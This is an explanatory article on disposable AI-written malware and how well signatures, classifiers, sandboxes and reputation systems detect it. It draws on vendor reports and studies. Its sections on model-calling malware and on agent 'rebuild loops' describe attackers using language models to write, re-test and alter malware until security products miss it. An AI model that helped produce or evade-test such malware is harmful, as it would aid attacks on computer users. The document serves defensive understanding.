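# Disposable AI-generated malware and the decline of signature-based detection

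## What disposable malware is and how security software recognizes malware

Malware is software made to harm, spy on or extort the people whose computers run it. Antivirus products have long relied on records of known malware. Defenders collect a malicious file, called a sample, store something that identifies it, and block whatever matches. Disposable malware is malware that an attacker uses briefly, sometimes against a single victim, and then replaces. Attackers could always work this way, but each replacement took skilled labor. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, can now do much of that work very cheaply. As attackers replace their malware more often, a list of known malicious programs may block fewer attacks.

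That depends on how heavily detection still relies on the list. In a current security product, the list is one check among several, and some of the later checks don't require anyone to have seen the file before.

### The path of one suspicious file

Suppose an employee opens an email attachment that puts an unfamiliar program on a company computer. The security software computes the file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte changes, and compares it with the hashes of known malware. It also searches the file for patterns that analysts found in earlier samples. These stored hashes and patterns are called signatures. Matching them is fast and rarely wrong, but it works only on what someone has already catalogued.

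If the software finds no match, it consults a reputation system, which rates a file by its age, how many other machines have it, who published it, and which web address it came from. A program that first appeared an hour ago from an unknown publisher has no record to suggest it is safe, but that isn't definite evidence that it is malicious.

The software then applies a classifier, a statistical model trained on large collections of harmless and malicious files, to estimate from the file's contents alone how likely it is to be malicious. Signature matching and this kind of classification are both called static detection because neither requires running the file.

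If the program does run, behavioral detection monitors what it does (which files it changes, which other programs it starts, where it connects) and can stop it partway. Companies usually buy this as endpoint detection and response (EDR), which records activity on each computer and flags suspicious sequences of actions.

Cases the software cannot settle go to an analyst, who examines the alerts together with telemetry, the records that security products send back from customers' machines, to work out whether an intruder is inside the network. Analysts also write new signatures, so a file can lead to a new entry in the signature list it was first checked against.

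Real products are less orderly than this. Microsoft says its current Defender antivirus has some engines that run on the customer's computer and others that run in the company's cloud, and several may examine the same file. Some simulate a program's execution before letting it run, so they don't fit neatly into either static or behavioral detection. Microsoft reports that the behavior engine alone treats more than 500 attack techniques as triggers for closer inspection. Customers can add human analysts as an extra service.

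Microsoft's *Detonating a bad rabbit* (2017) shows how these checks handled the first 15 minutes of Bad Rabbit, a form of ransomware (malware that locks up a victim's files and demands payment). At 11:17 on the morning of October 24, 2017, a user in St. Petersburg downloaded what looked like a software update. The antivirus program flagged the file as suspicious and queried the cloud service, whose models also rated it suspicious, but not with enough confidence to block it. The service instructed the computer to hold the file and upload a copy. Within seconds, a neural network put the probability of malware at 81.6%. Microsoft had set the default blocking threshold at 90% to avoid blocking legitimate programs, so the ransomware ran.

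Eight more customers became victims while the cloud service ran the copy in a sandbox, an isolated machine for watching dangerous programs. Using the program's behavior as well as its contents, a classifier then identified it as malware with 90.7% confidence. When a tenth customer downloaded the file at 11:31, the service blocked it. From then on, the service could recognize the file by its hash alone and block it immediately on any customer's machine.

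A list of known malware is therefore very useful when the same file comes back. Nine people were infected, and everyone after them was safe. Had the attackers prepared a different file for each target, the hash would have protected nobody, because no file would have appeared twice. The service's other defenses would have fared better. Its classifiers weighed thousands of features instead of one fingerprint, and a rewritten program that encrypted files in the same way would have behaved much the same in the sandbox. It is unclear whether that program would also have cleared the threshold, since the original did so by only 0.7 points. Microsoft notes that a customer who accepted more false alarms could have set a lower threshold and stopped the first infection.

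This is a vendor's account of its own success, and it is nine years old, but the premise behind such products has not changed. Microsoft now introduces its protection tools by observing that "as soon as one variant is identified, another takes its place." A variant is a version of a malicious program with different file contents but the same purpose.

### Where the model comes in

Security firms use "AI malware" for things that have little in common. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, gathered 405 samples for *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), using criteria broad enough to include cryptocurrency miners that merely had "ChatGPT" in the filename. Recorded Future's *AI Malware* is stricter and names five types: malware translated, generated, deployed or driven by a language model, and malware with a model embedded in it. Recorded Future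 knew of no confirmed example of the embedded type in public reporting.

It is more useful to classify disposable malware by whether the model generates code before the attack, while the malware is running, or after a security product has detected malware.

**AI-written malware** is the ordinary case. A person asks a model for code and then uses the resulting program like any other; the finished file need not contain any AI. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3% of 832 accounts that the AI developer Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity used AI to write malware, or about 560 accounts in a year. This was the most common use among the banned accounts. The figure covers only people whom one company caught abusing its own models, so it does not measure what share of malware in circulation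 was written with AI.

SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026) summarizes a small example, an intrusion on June 3, 2026 that the security firm Huntress investigated. The attacker logged in with stolen credentials and ran a script that listed the company's users and computers. The script's title, "100% Working AD Information Gathering Script - FULLY FIXED", suggests that the attacker had repeatedly asked a chatbot to fix it. Because the script was a one-off, signature-based antivirus had no signature that matched it, but the rest of the intrusion followed a familiar pattern that gave defenders other signs to detect.

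**Model-calling malware** contacts a language model while it runs and acts on the reply. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) lists five malware families (groups of samples that share code or design) with what Google considered new AI capabilities. Google had seen three of them in real operations and classed the other two as experimental. PROMPTFLUX, one of the experimental families, was meant to use Google's Gemini model to rewrite its own source code, and one version was meant to do this every hour. But its author had left the self-rewriting function disabled in the code that Google examined, and Google judged the program incapable of compromising a device or network.

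A Russian government-backed group used PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine. The malware queried a model for commands that would collect documents and system information. The model determined the malware's next actions, which doesn't require a new file for each victim. The same is true of PROMPTSPY, an Android program described in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), which sends Gemini a description of the phone's screen and gets back taps and swipes to perform. Malware can therefore depend on a model at every step and still keep the same file, which a signature can match.

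Malware that calls a model while it runs is also in the minority. The security company Arctic Wolf collected 22,331 files that showed signs of AI involvement between February 2025 and February 2026, and found code for calling a model at runtime in roughly 8% of them. Much of that use was primitive, such as making up names or composing messages.

**Agent-rebuilt malware** is the newest of these. In an automated process called a rebuild loop, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) check whether security products have begun to detect an attacker's malware. If so, the agents alter it, test it again and prepare the new version for use. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a rebuild loop that a Russian espionage group ran with the company's Claude models. The malware on the victim's computer need not contact a model, so a sample by itself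 may look no different from AI-written malware. The difference is that agents replace detected malware faster and with less human effort.

Whether people think AI has changed the threat often depends on which of these they have in mind. In Unit 42's *AI, Automation and Attacks*, its director of threat intelligence, Andy Piazza, mentions both AI-written and model-calling malware and holds that AI-driven threats are not yet a fundamentally new class of risk, but expects that to change as adoption grows. Anthropic is more alarmed, but both could be right because Anthropic's concern is the rebuild loop. It says capable attackers can now, "at least in theory", get around traditional detections faster than defenders can produce them.

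### Ephemeral malware, vibeware and polymorphic malware

In IBM's *A Slopoly start to AI-enhanced ransomware attacks*, the company's X-Force security team calls disposable malware "ephemeral malware" and says it "can be single use and re-developed on the fly". X-Force's main worry in that passage is attribution. Analysts often identify attackers by the tools they reuse, and a group that writes a program for one job and then discards it leaves much less evidence of who it is. X-Force is also describing where it expects malware to go. Its own example, an AI-written program that it named Slopoly, kept a ransomware group connected to one server for more than a week.

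In *APT36*, a study for the security company Bitdefender, Schipor, Vrabie and colleagues use "vibeware" for a way of producing malware in which AI coding tools turn out many mediocre programs. The word plays on "vibe coding", which means letting an AI tool write software while paying little attention to the code. They apply the term to a Pakistan-based espionage group that made new variants daily, and compare the effect to a denial-of-service attack, which overwhelms its target with volume. Here the target is defenders' capacity to detect malware.

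Disposable malware and vibeware overlap but are not the same. An intelligence agency might have its best programmers build a tool by hand for a single operation, which would make it disposable but not vibeware. A sloppy AI-written program that stays in use for months has all the faults of vibeware, but it is not disposable in any useful sense.

Schipor and colleagues regard the move to vibeware as a technical regression. They think it targets signature-based detection, which modern products moved beyond long ago, and that a program's behavior is still the most lasting way to identify it. Bitdefender has a commercial interest in this view because it sells products that detect behavior, but the Bad Rabbit case also supports it.

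Malware authors were changing their programs' appearance to escape signatures long before language models existed. MITRE's *Obfuscated Files or Information* (2024), an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, defines polymorphic code as code that mutates into a different version of itself each time it runs while still serving its original purpose. In the classic form, a fixed set of rules disguises the program anew each time, but the underlying program stays the same. Defenders who can remove the disguise find the program they already know. Microsoft built its emulation engine partly to do this, by letting a suspicious file unpack itself in a simulated environment and then inspecting the result.

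Disposable malware doesn't need to change itself. The attacker, or the attacker's agents, writes a new program elsewhere, and it may share no underlying code with the old one. In that case, security software can't recognize the new program by removing a disguise to expose familiar code. But both programs still have the same job and must do whatever that job requires on a computer.

In practice they may share more than that, because language models tend to produce recurring patterns. Arctic Wolf found its 22,331 files by searching for such patterns, including tutorial-style comments, numbered task lists and emoji, so a kind of signature can work on AI-written code. But legitimate programmers use the same models, so these patterns are evidence that a program was written with AI, not that it is malicious.

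Writers on AI malware use "polymorphic" loosely. Google Threat Intelligence Group has a section on evasion and polymorphism that discusses programs whose developers apparently had a model pad them with irrelevant code. The padding disguises the programs, but they do not mutate when they run. Comments in Slopoly's code describe it as polymorphic, but IBM found that it cannot modify itself. PROMPTFLUX would have been polymorphic if it had worked, using a language model instead of fixed rules to change its code.

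### Three claims to test

Warnings about disposable AI-generated malware tend to combine three claims that need separate evidence: that it exists, that it reaches victims, and that it defeats current defenses. A file in a public malware collection shows that someone made it, but its maker may be a researcher, a student or a security team testing its own products. Showing that malware reaches victims requires telemetry or an investigated break-in. Unit 42 searched its records for the 405 samples and found 12 on customers' computers, in endpoint data that ends in June 2025.

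Later checks can still stop malware that signature matching misses. Arctic Wolf reports that signature-based antivirus detected nothing in 39% of its files when it collected them, but that its own endpoint product blocked most of the samples it tested in the laboratory before they could run. Unit 42 says that Palo Alto Networks products blocked every attempt to deliver a sample to a customer. However, Unit 42 looked up the hashes of files that somebody had already collected, and that list may never have included a program that an attacker used once and discarded.

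## How signatures work and how far they had declined before language models

Blocking a file by its hash does little to stop an attacker who uses each file only once. A hash is the narrowest kind of signature, and analysts also write broader ones that can match files nobody has collected yet. However, a signature that tolerates more change in malware is also more likely to match harmless software.

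### From exact hashes to family patterns

An exact hash matches one file and its identical copies. Bianco (2013), in *The Pyramid of Pain*, calls hashes the most accurate indicators a defender could hope for, since two different files almost never share one. False alarms usually happen because someone added a harmless file to the list of malicious files by mistake. But any change to a malicious file, however small, stops the hash from matching it.

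Investigators can use fuzzy hashes, which are similar for similar files, to match files that aren't identical. Someone then has to set a similarity threshold, and a looser threshold catches more variants but also flags more harmless files.

**A byte or text pattern** matches any file that contains certain content. Analysts commonly write these patterns as YARA rules, a shared format in which each rule lists pieces of text or sequences of bytes and states which combination of them a file must contain. For example, the AI-written script from the Huntress investigation had a title ending in "FULLY FIXED". A rule that searched for the title would match every copy that kept it, whatever else the attacker changed, but would miss any copy with a new title. It would also match the same script if an administrator were using it legitimately to list a company's computers. Analysts reduce both problems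 by combining several features in one rule and testing it on large collections of harmless files before using it.

**A family-level pattern** matches a feature that members of a malware family share, such as an unusual encryption routine or the protocol they use to contact the attacker's server. Bianco points out that changing a distinctive protocol can require substantial rewriting. Unit 42 found seven builds of the FunkSec ransomware, all from one codebase and dating from the first six days of January 2025. Blocking them by exact hash takes seven signatures, and an eighth build would need another. One good pattern for the shared code could cover all seven and quite possibly the eighth. However, malware authors also borrow code from public projects, and a pattern that matches borrowed code will also flag other programs that contain it.

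These products scan so many files that even a small error rate causes many false alarms. The security company OpenText (2025) says its customers' computers encounter hundreds of thousands of never-before-seen application files every day. A pattern that wrongly matched one in a thousand of them would cause hundreds of false alarms a day, and a vendor maintains many patterns.

### A campaign with 1,000 victims

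Suppose that attackers hit 1,000 victims one after another, that all the victims use the same security product, and that a signature arrives after the tenth. (In the Bad Rabbit outbreak, Microsoft's cloud service began blocking the file after nine.)

If the attackers use one file throughout, an exact hash protects the remaining 990. If they use each file on only five victims, they have finished with two files by the time the signature arrives, and hashes of those two files protect nobody else. The vendor can keep adding hashes, but if each one takes as long as the first, it will always arrive after the attackers have moved on to another file.

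There is a middle ground between these cases. If each file reaches *k* victims and its hash arrives after *d* of them, the hash protects a share of 1 − *d*/*k*, or nobody at all once *k* is no larger than *d*. With a delay of ten victims, the numbers are:

| Victims per file | Files in the campaign | Victims whom exact hashes protect |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 990 |
| 50 | 20 | 800 |
| 20 | 50 | 500 |
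| 10 or fewer | 100 or more | 0 |

Attackers can therefore make hashes useless by replacing files faster than the vendor can respond, even if they use each file on several victims. If the vendor's hashes arrived after two victims instead of ten, they would protect three out of every five people, or 600 in total, even against attackers who changed files every five victims.

A family pattern changes the result more. Suppose the vendor releases one after the tenth victim and it matches 60% of the later variants. It would protect about 594 of the remaining 990, even though nobody has seen those files before. A pattern usually takes longer to write than a hash, but the delay matters less here, since a pattern released after the hundredth victim would still protect 540.

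The 60% is the important number, and it depends on how much code the variants share. They tend to share a lot when a person has to write each one, because people would rather edit an old program than start again. If a language model wrote each variant largely from scratch and the pattern matched only 10% of them, the pattern would protect 99 people.

### How quickly files changed a decade ago

Attackers were using most malware files against very few victims long before language models could write usable code. Verizon's *2015 Data Breach Investigations Report* drew on data from four security vendors, covering about 170 million malware events at nearly 10,000 organizations during 2014. Depending on the source, 70 to 90% of the samples were unique to a single organization.

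Verizon called a sample "unique" if no other known malware matched it byte for byte. Most of these files were altered copies of existing programs. According to Verizon, criminals made simple modifications that changed a program's hash but not its behavior, which often produced millions of "different" samples of the same program. Where analysts could identify the family, 20 families made up about 70% of all malware activity. A good pattern for one family could therefore still detect many samples with different hashes.

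The 70 to 90% is also a share of files, and the share of attacks that hashes miss can be very different. If 90 of 100 malicious files each reach one organization and the other ten each reach 100 organizations, then 90% of the files are unique to one organization, but they account for only 90 of 1,090 arrivals, or about 8%.

Verizon's *2016 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that in one of its larger datasets, defenders saw 99% of malware hashes for 58 seconds or less. Verizon took this as a sign of how quickly attackers were modifying their code. But the figure measures the time between the first and last sighting of each hash, and most malware in the data appeared only once. A file seen once has a lifespan of zero seconds by this measure, even if the attacker used it for months on computers outside the dataset. The figure is good evidence that defenders seldom saw the same file twice,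 but it doesn't show that attackers were replacing their malware every minute.

Verizon found that only about 20,000 of the almost 3.8 million hashes in its contributors' data, roughly one in 190, appeared at more than one organization. Some files probably still recurred very often. Unit 42's *2016 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR)* (2016) describes the data that Palo Alto Networks gave Verizon that year, which covered over 38 million sessions carrying 2.7 million unique samples, an average of 14 sessions per sample. If most of those samples also appeared only once, a small minority must have appeared a great many times, and an exact hash works very well for those files.

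Verizon's figures cover only malware that defenders managed to collect. They are a useful baseline because they show that malware was already being replaced rapidly without AI, years before ChatGPT, but they can't measure what AI has added since.

OpenText has the closest recent equivalent, though the figures are not directly comparable because it counts individual PCs and Verizon counted organizations. Unique variants made up 86.2% of the malware in OpenText's data in 2019, 87.5% in 2022 and 86.5% in 2024. Another 11.6% of variants in 2024 appeared on only a handful of PCs and 1.7% on between 11 and 100, leaving about 0.2% on more than 100.

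The share of unique variants barely changed while language models became an everyday programming tool. This is only weak evidence against the idea that AI had transformed malware by 2024. Nearly 87% of variants were already unique, so making it easier to replace files could not raise the share much, and attackers could make ten times as many files without changing it at all.

Counts of malicious files don't settle this, because they disagree. Kaspersky, another security company, detected an average of 500,000 malicious files a day in 2025, only 7% more than the year before, according to *Kaspersky reports sharp rise in daily malicious file detections in 2025*. WatchGuard's *Over 1500% Increase in New, Unique Malware Highlights Growing Security Complexity* (2026) reports that new malware rose by 1,548% between the third and fourth quarters of 2025. WatchGuard counted malware it had never seen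 before, while Kaspersky counted all the malicious files it detected, so both figures could be right. But WatchGuard's press release doesn't attribute the jump to AI, and a rise that steep could come from one large campaign.

### Cohen's proof that no detector is perfect

Better signatures can narrow the gap, but no detection program can close it completely. In the 1980s, the computer scientist Fred Cohen showed that no detector can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it is a virus. *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) defines a virus as a program that spreads by inserting copies of itself, possibly evolved ones, into other programs.

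Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, argues by contradiction. Assume that such a perfect detector exists. A programmer could then write a program that runs the detector on itself and does the opposite of what the answer implies:

- If the detector answers "virus", the program infects nothing. It is therefore not a virus, and the detector was wrong.
- If the detector answers "not a virus", the program infects other files. It is therefore a virus, and the detector was wrong again.

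The detector fails either way, so no perfect detector can exist. This holds however sophisticated the detector is and however fast the computer runs. The argument also extends beyond the narrow definition of a virus to malware that doesn't infect other programs, which includes much modern malware. For example, a program could steal files only if the detector classifies it as harmless.

Cohen used similar reasoning to show that no program can always determine whether two versions of a virus are equivalent, so a flawless pattern for a whole virus family is also impossible in general.

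The proof rules out only a detector that is right about every possible program, which nobody needs. Cohen noted that a suitable detector can catch any particular virus, but that someone can write a virus to evade any particular detector. (Later theorists found contrived exceptions to the first claim, self-modifying viruses that no program can detect in all their forms without also flagging a harmless program.) Cohen also suggested accepting some false alarms and misses in order to catch many viruses, as security products do today.

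Cohen also concluded that perfect detection by behavior is impossible, so the result does not justify replacing signatures with behavioral detection. He gave the example of a compiler, the tool that turns a programmer's code into a working program. A compiler doing its normal job fits his definition of a virus when it compiles a new version of itself.

So the theorem doesn't settle whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in practice. Defenders still need to know how many attacks they can stop at a tolerable rate of false alarms, and how much effort an attacker needs to evade detection.

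### The Pyramid of Pain

David Bianco, a security analyst, proposed a way to think about the attacker's costs. In February 2013 the security firm Mandiant published a report on a Chinese espionage group, with appendices full of technical details that defenders could use to detect it. Bianco noticed that people were busy discussing the list of the group's domain names and paying much less attention to the information on how its 40 or more tools behaved. He responded with a pyramid that ranks indicators by how much trouble an attacker has when defenders detect and block them. From top to bottom:

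| Level | What the attacker has to do |
|---|---|
| Tactics, techniques and procedures (how the attacker works) | Learn new ways of working, or give up |
| Tools | Find or write another tool, then learn to use it well |
| Network and host artifacts (distinctive traces of a tool) | Work out what gave the tool away and fix it |
| Domain names | Register and host a new name, which may take a day or two to work everywhere |
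| IP addresses | Switch to another address, with very little effort |
| Hashes | Make any change to the file |

This is a reason not to rely on exact hashes, but it doesn't apply to all signatures. Bianco puts fuzzy hashes near the top, at the level of tools, along with antivirus signatures and YARA rules that still match after moderate changes to a file. A defender who can recognize a tool in many forms may force the attacker to abandon it.

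Defenders still use the ranking. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense based a project on it in 2023, and *Summiting the Pyramid* (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024) repeats the ranking's main claim that detection at its higher levels makes adversaries work harder.

Detection higher up the pyramid is also harder for defenders. Sqrrl, a security company where Bianco worked, added a second scale for this difficulty in *A Framework for Cyber Threat Hunting Part 1* (2015). Defenders can easily obtain hashes and load them into their products. Techniques are much harder to use because an analyst can recognize one only after piecing together how an attack unfolded, and Sqrrl judged that most security tools of the time were poorly suited to this work.

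Language models could weaken the tools level of the pyramid in particular. Bianco ranked tools so high because replacing one takes time for research, development and training, and a model can now do much of the development. Schipor and colleagues describe how AI lets attackers port a program's logic to an unfamiliar programming language, which once took significant time and effort. AI could save attackers the most effort in replacing whole tools, since changing a hash was already almost effortless. The top level is less exposed, because a new program that works the same way as the old one still gives defenders the same behavior to detect.

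### Whether antivirus had already moved on

Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017, thinks the industry dealt with this problem years ago. In *AI malware* (2026), an interview with his employer, the security company Expel, he says vendors "got rid of static signature-based antiviruses" because attackers could defeat them by changing a couple of bytes. The vendors moved to behavioral detection instead. Self-rewriting malware is decades old and criminals can buy it on underground markets, so Hutchins sees no reason for them to adopt a worse version just because it uses AI.

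Schipor and colleagues also think that modern products moved beyond signature-based detection long ago. But in the same study they say that most detection engines rely on signatures and behavioral patterns, and that vendors have tuned both heavily to common programming languages. If so, vendors have added to signatures more than they have replaced them, and unfamiliar code can hinder some behavioral detection too.

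Signatures also appear to be far from gone, judging by WatchGuard's data. WatchGuard warns that 23% of the malware its products detected in 2025 evaded traditional signatures, which means signatures could catch the other 77%. The true share is probably lower, because the calculation excludes malware that WatchGuard's products, including their signatures, missed altogether. WatchGuard also describes reactive, signature-based defenses as still common among customers, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the industry got rid of them.

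The disagreement is smaller than it sounds. Verizon's slogan in 2015 was "Signatures alone are dead", but Verizon added that antivirus software was still quarantining malware every day. Unit 42's *2015 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR)* (2015) endorsed the slogan and warned that matching has limited value when attackers use malware only once or a handful of times. Security vendors have an interest in saying this, since they sell the alternatives, but the Verizon data support them. An antivirus product that only matched signatures was already obsolete about a decade ago, but that doesn't make signatures useless as one check among several.

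Vendors keep signatures partly because they are fast and use little computing power. A computer can check a hash against a long list almost instantly, without running the file. By contrast, when Bad Rabbit appeared, Microsoft's cloud service took 14 minutes to reach a firm verdict on a file it had never seen. Signatures also filter out known files, leaving fewer for sandboxes and analysts to examine, which matters to a company that detects half a million malicious files a day.

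A low rate of false alarms also lets the software block a file immediately. When a file's hash matches a signature, the file is almost certain to be malware. Microsoft's classifier rated Bad Rabbit as only fairly likely to be malware, so it was allowed to run on its first victims' computers.

Attackers also reuse old malware, even when they can easily make more. The Pakistan-based group in Schipor and colleagues' study produced new variants every day but still used a loader that researchers had already identified in earlier campaigns. The group also kept established attack tools as a fallback in case the AI-written ones failed. Another of its programs, which the security company Zscaler had previously documented, showed no significant changes.

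## How reputation systems treat files and addresses nobody has seen before

A reputation system can act on a file that matches no signature, because it checks for evidence that the file is trustworthy as well as evidence that it is malicious. An attacker who keeps replacing malware may evade the signatures, but the malware never builds up a good record.

### How a reputation system scores a download

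Google built a reputation system called CAMP into its Chrome browser, and Rajab, Ballard and colleagues (2013), in *CAMP*, describe how it worked. It judged a program by its history and surroundings and didn't need to examine the code. When someone downloaded a Windows program:

1. The browser compared the web address with a list of known malicious addresses, and warned the user if it matched.
2. It checked allowlists of trusted websites and publishers. Google added a website or publisher only after at least 90 days of downloads without any sign of malware. Chrome could settle about 70% of downloads without asking the server.
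3. For the rest, the browser sent Google the file's hash and size, the web and IP addresses it came from, the pages that led to it, and any digital signature. A publisher signs a program to show who released it and that nobody has altered it since. (These signatures have nothing to do with the malware signatures in antivirus software.)
4. The server looked up the record of each item. If ten earlier downloads had come from the same IP address and six were malicious, the record was six out of ten. Google kept similar counts for whole websites and for blocks of neighboring IP addresses, so a new file could inherit a bad record from its source.
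5. The server compared these counts with fixed thresholds and returned a verdict of benign, malicious or unknown. A file was "unknown" if Google had never analyzed it, no trusted publisher had signed it, and neither the file nor the site was popular.

Chrome warned users about unknown files as well as malicious ones.

Microsoft's SmartScreen does a similar job in Windows, but it relies mainly on the history of the file and its publisher. *Best Practices for SmartScreen AppRep* (Lawrence, 2024) explains that SmartScreen draws on a Microsoft service that tracks many billions of files. The service can report when Microsoft first saw a file, how common it is, and whether there is any evidence that it is malicious or safe. Lawrence works on Microsoft's Defender antivirus but writes in a personal capacity.

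Google tested CAMP on about 200 million Chrome users between February and July 2012, using its own malware analysis system to check the verdicts. In June, CAMP caught around 70% of the malware. It wrongly flagged about 1% of harmless programs for most of the test, and about 2% at its worst. Its overall accuracy was 98.6%, but most downloads are harmless, so a system that approved all of them would also have scored well.

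Rajab and colleagues also used four antivirus products, without access to the vendors' cloud services, to scan about 8,400 programs flagged by CAMP. The best product recognized 25% of them, and all four together recognized less than 40%. Because CAMP's false alarm rate was so low, the researchers concluded that antivirus products were missing recent malware. But CAMP received 8 to 10 million requests a day, so a 1% rate would mean roughly 90,000 false alarms among the 200,000 to 300,000 downloads it flagged daily. Some of the programs that the antivirus products passed were probably harmless.

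### When newness counts against the attacker

In February 2012, years before language models, CAMP detected a campaign that used disposable files. The attackers distributed a fake antivirus program and changed the file about every ten minutes. Google saw more than 41,000 different files that behaved similarly. When the researchers submitted one of them to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus engines, only one of 40 engines recognized it.

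At the start of the campaign, Google had not analyzed any of these files. CAMP labeled them "unknown," and Chrome warned the people downloading them, including the first person to download a file.

Without a trusted publisher's signature or a popular download site, the attackers could have avoided that label only by keeping one file in circulation until it became popular. That would have given defenders time to collect it and write a detection signature.

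Rajab and colleagues call the "unknown" verdict a very strong indicator that a program is malicious. Their evidence is that 74% of the sites serving unknown programs had disappeared from Chrome's requests by the next day, which they attribute to attackers moving on to new sites. However, a harmless site that gets one download a week would disappear from the requests in the same way. Over ten days, Google's analysis confirmed only 0.02% of the sites as malicious and cleared 8%. The researchers checked the most popular of the cleared sites by hand and found that almost all hosted dangerous downloads. The true share of malicious sites was therefore higher than 0.02%, by an unknown amount.

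Symantec's Polonium gave each machine a reputation score and assumed that good files tend to appear on many machines, and on well-kept ones. It raised or lowered each file's reputation according to the machines that had it, then adjusted the machines' scores according to their files, and repeated this several times. In *Polonium*, Chau, Nachenberg and colleagues (2011) tested the system on records of 903 million files and 48 million machines.

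Polonium's results depended heavily on how many machines had a file. Among files on at least four machines, it caught 87% of the malware while wrongly flagging 1% of the harmless files. Among files on two or three machines, it caught only 48%, which the researchers considered too low to be usable. They suggested that Polonium return "unknown" for files on fewer than about five machines. About 850 million of the 903 million files had appeared on only one machine.

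A later Symantec system, which Tamersoy and colleagues (2014) describe in *Guilt by Association*, judges a file by the known files that appear alongside it. Li, Roundy and colleagues (2017) point out in *Large-Scale Identification of Malicious Singleton Files* that both systems need to see a file several times, so they can protect only its later victims. Disposable malware may not have any later victims.

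Reputation systems differ most in how they handle files and addresses they have no data on. CAMP warned the user, while Polonium was meant to leave such files to Symantec's other tools. For ordinary software, this choice matters only while a program is new, but it always matters for disposable malware, which is new each time it is used.

### Most new files are harmless

Legitimate software also produces huge numbers of files that nobody has seen before. Li and colleagues studied billions of program files on 100 million computers and found that 94% were each on only one machine when the security software had to judge them. These files included 80 harmless ones for every malicious one, so if a product had blocked every file that was new to it, 80 out of every 81 blocks would have been mistakes.

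When a legitimate company gives every customer a different file, it usually does so unintentionally. The largest source of these unique files was Microsoft's .NET framework, which converts a program into a form suited to the computer it runs on, often producing a file that exists nowhere else. Some programs contain a serial number or license key, and others have gone through copy-protection tools. An interrupted download also looks like a unique file.

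Jonas, Herley and colleagues (2011), in *A Large-Scale Study of File Prevalence*, reported less extreme results but reached a similar conclusion. They examined reports from 20.7 million Windows computers, mostly covering the main program files of installed software, and found that more than half of the files each appeared on only one computer. After the first month, each additional computer still contributed an average of 1.6 files that none of the others had reported, and this number did not fall as millions more computers joined. A reference library of 21 million files maintained by NIST, the US standards agency, contained only 0.26% of the files in the study. Listing all harmless software is therefore about as unrealistic as listing all malware.

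The ratio of 80 to 1 does not apply directly to downloads. Many of the harmless files in Li and colleagues' data were created on the computer where they were found rather than downloaded, so a system like CAMP would never have checked them. An unknown program from an unknown website is probably much more suspicious than an unknown file that .NET has just created.

Newness is most useful when combined with other evidence. Li and colleagues built a classifier for files seen on only one machine that caught 92% of the malicious files and wrongly flagged 1.4% of the harmless ones. If those rates held for 1,000 malicious files and 80,000 harmless ones, the classifier would raise 1,120 false alarms, far fewer than the 80,000 from blocking everything but still more than the 920 malicious files it would catch.

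### What this costs new developers

False alarms mainly affect developers whose software has few users. In its March 2026 false-alarm test, the antivirus tester AV-Comparatives (2026) expects most wrongly flagged files to have at most a few hundred users. Antivirus vendors usually approve popular programs in advance or correct mistakes quickly because so many people notice them.

Microsoft tells developers that SmartScreen may warn users about a new program even if the developer has signed it. Building enough trust to stop the warnings can take several weeks and hundreds of clean installs. An unsigned program starts again from zero with every update, while a signed one can benefit from its publisher's record. Developers can avoid the warnings by distributing their software through the Microsoft Store.

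Even files from well-known publishers can be unfamiliar to a reputation system. Lawrence describes a Microsoft employee who downloaded an Adobe installer and got a warning that the file was uncommon and from an unknown publisher. Adobe had added different tracking data to each download, and a strict setting on the employee's computer made Windows treat the altered file as unsigned. SmartScreen could then assess the file only by its hash, which no other download shared.

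A developer can also lose a good record through no fault of their own. In *Trusted Signing*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, Gregory N (2026) reports that all of a small company's newly signed programs began triggering warnings around April 1, 2026. The company had not changed how it signed its software, but Microsoft's signing service had started using a different certificate of its own. This is one developer's account, but it shows how much a small publisher can depend on a record it doesn't control.

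### Whether AI-written software makes newness less suspicious

Language models also help people write legitimate programs, and many of those programs will have only a few users. In *The Vibe Coding Effect?* (2026), Tilley reports that developers published 235,800 new apps in Apple's App Store in the first quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier, and names AI coding tools as the likely cause. TechSpot (2026) reports that the store is on track for more than a million new apps in 2026. The previous record was 890,000, in 2016.

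These figures are only a rough guide, because Apple's store is a controlled channel and most of the unknown programs on company computers come from elsewhere. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* (2026) is more relevant. It examines a week of telemetry from June 2026, during which the security company's software stopped AI coding agents from running programs with poor reputations. None of the programs Sophos examined appeared to be malicious. However, these blocks belonged to a category that made up only about 4% of the blocked agent activity, counted by machine.

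Nobody appears to have measured whether newness has become a weaker sign of malware. Doing so would require separate counts of harmless and malicious new programs, since malware may be multiplying too. If both doubled, an unknown file would be as likely to be malicious as before, but users would see twice as many false alarms. If only the harmless programs doubled, the ratio of harmless to malicious programs would rise from 80:1 to 160:1, and a block on an unknown file would be about half as likely to be correct. A security vendor could find out by repeating Li and colleagues' study with current telemetry, preferably counting downloaded programs separately.

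### Short-lived domains and trusted cloud services

Reputation systems also rate web addresses, but attackers can replace those too. The attackers behind the fake antivirus program used more than 13,000 domain names in about two weeks, and half of the names were active for less than seven minutes. To keep up, a blocklist's maintainers would have had to find each name, analyze what it was serving and send users an update within minutes. Rajab and colleagues found it difficult even to download a copy of the malware because the names stopped working so soon.

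Blocklists generally did badly against such addresses. The researchers checked five well-known services for 10,000 web addresses that CAMP considered malicious. The best service, from Trend Micro, listed 11% as malicious and had no information on another 65%. If it had treated every unknown address as malicious, it would have caught 76% of them but also flagged 59% of the addresses that CAMP considered harmless.

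The attackers were less careful with their servers, and all of this activity came from five IP addresses. CAMP's records for IP addresses could therefore link a new domain name to earlier malware. Rajab and colleagues suspected that the attackers hadn't changed servers because few blocklists covered IP addresses at the time. Changing servers takes little effort, so defenders can't count on attackers to keep reusing them.

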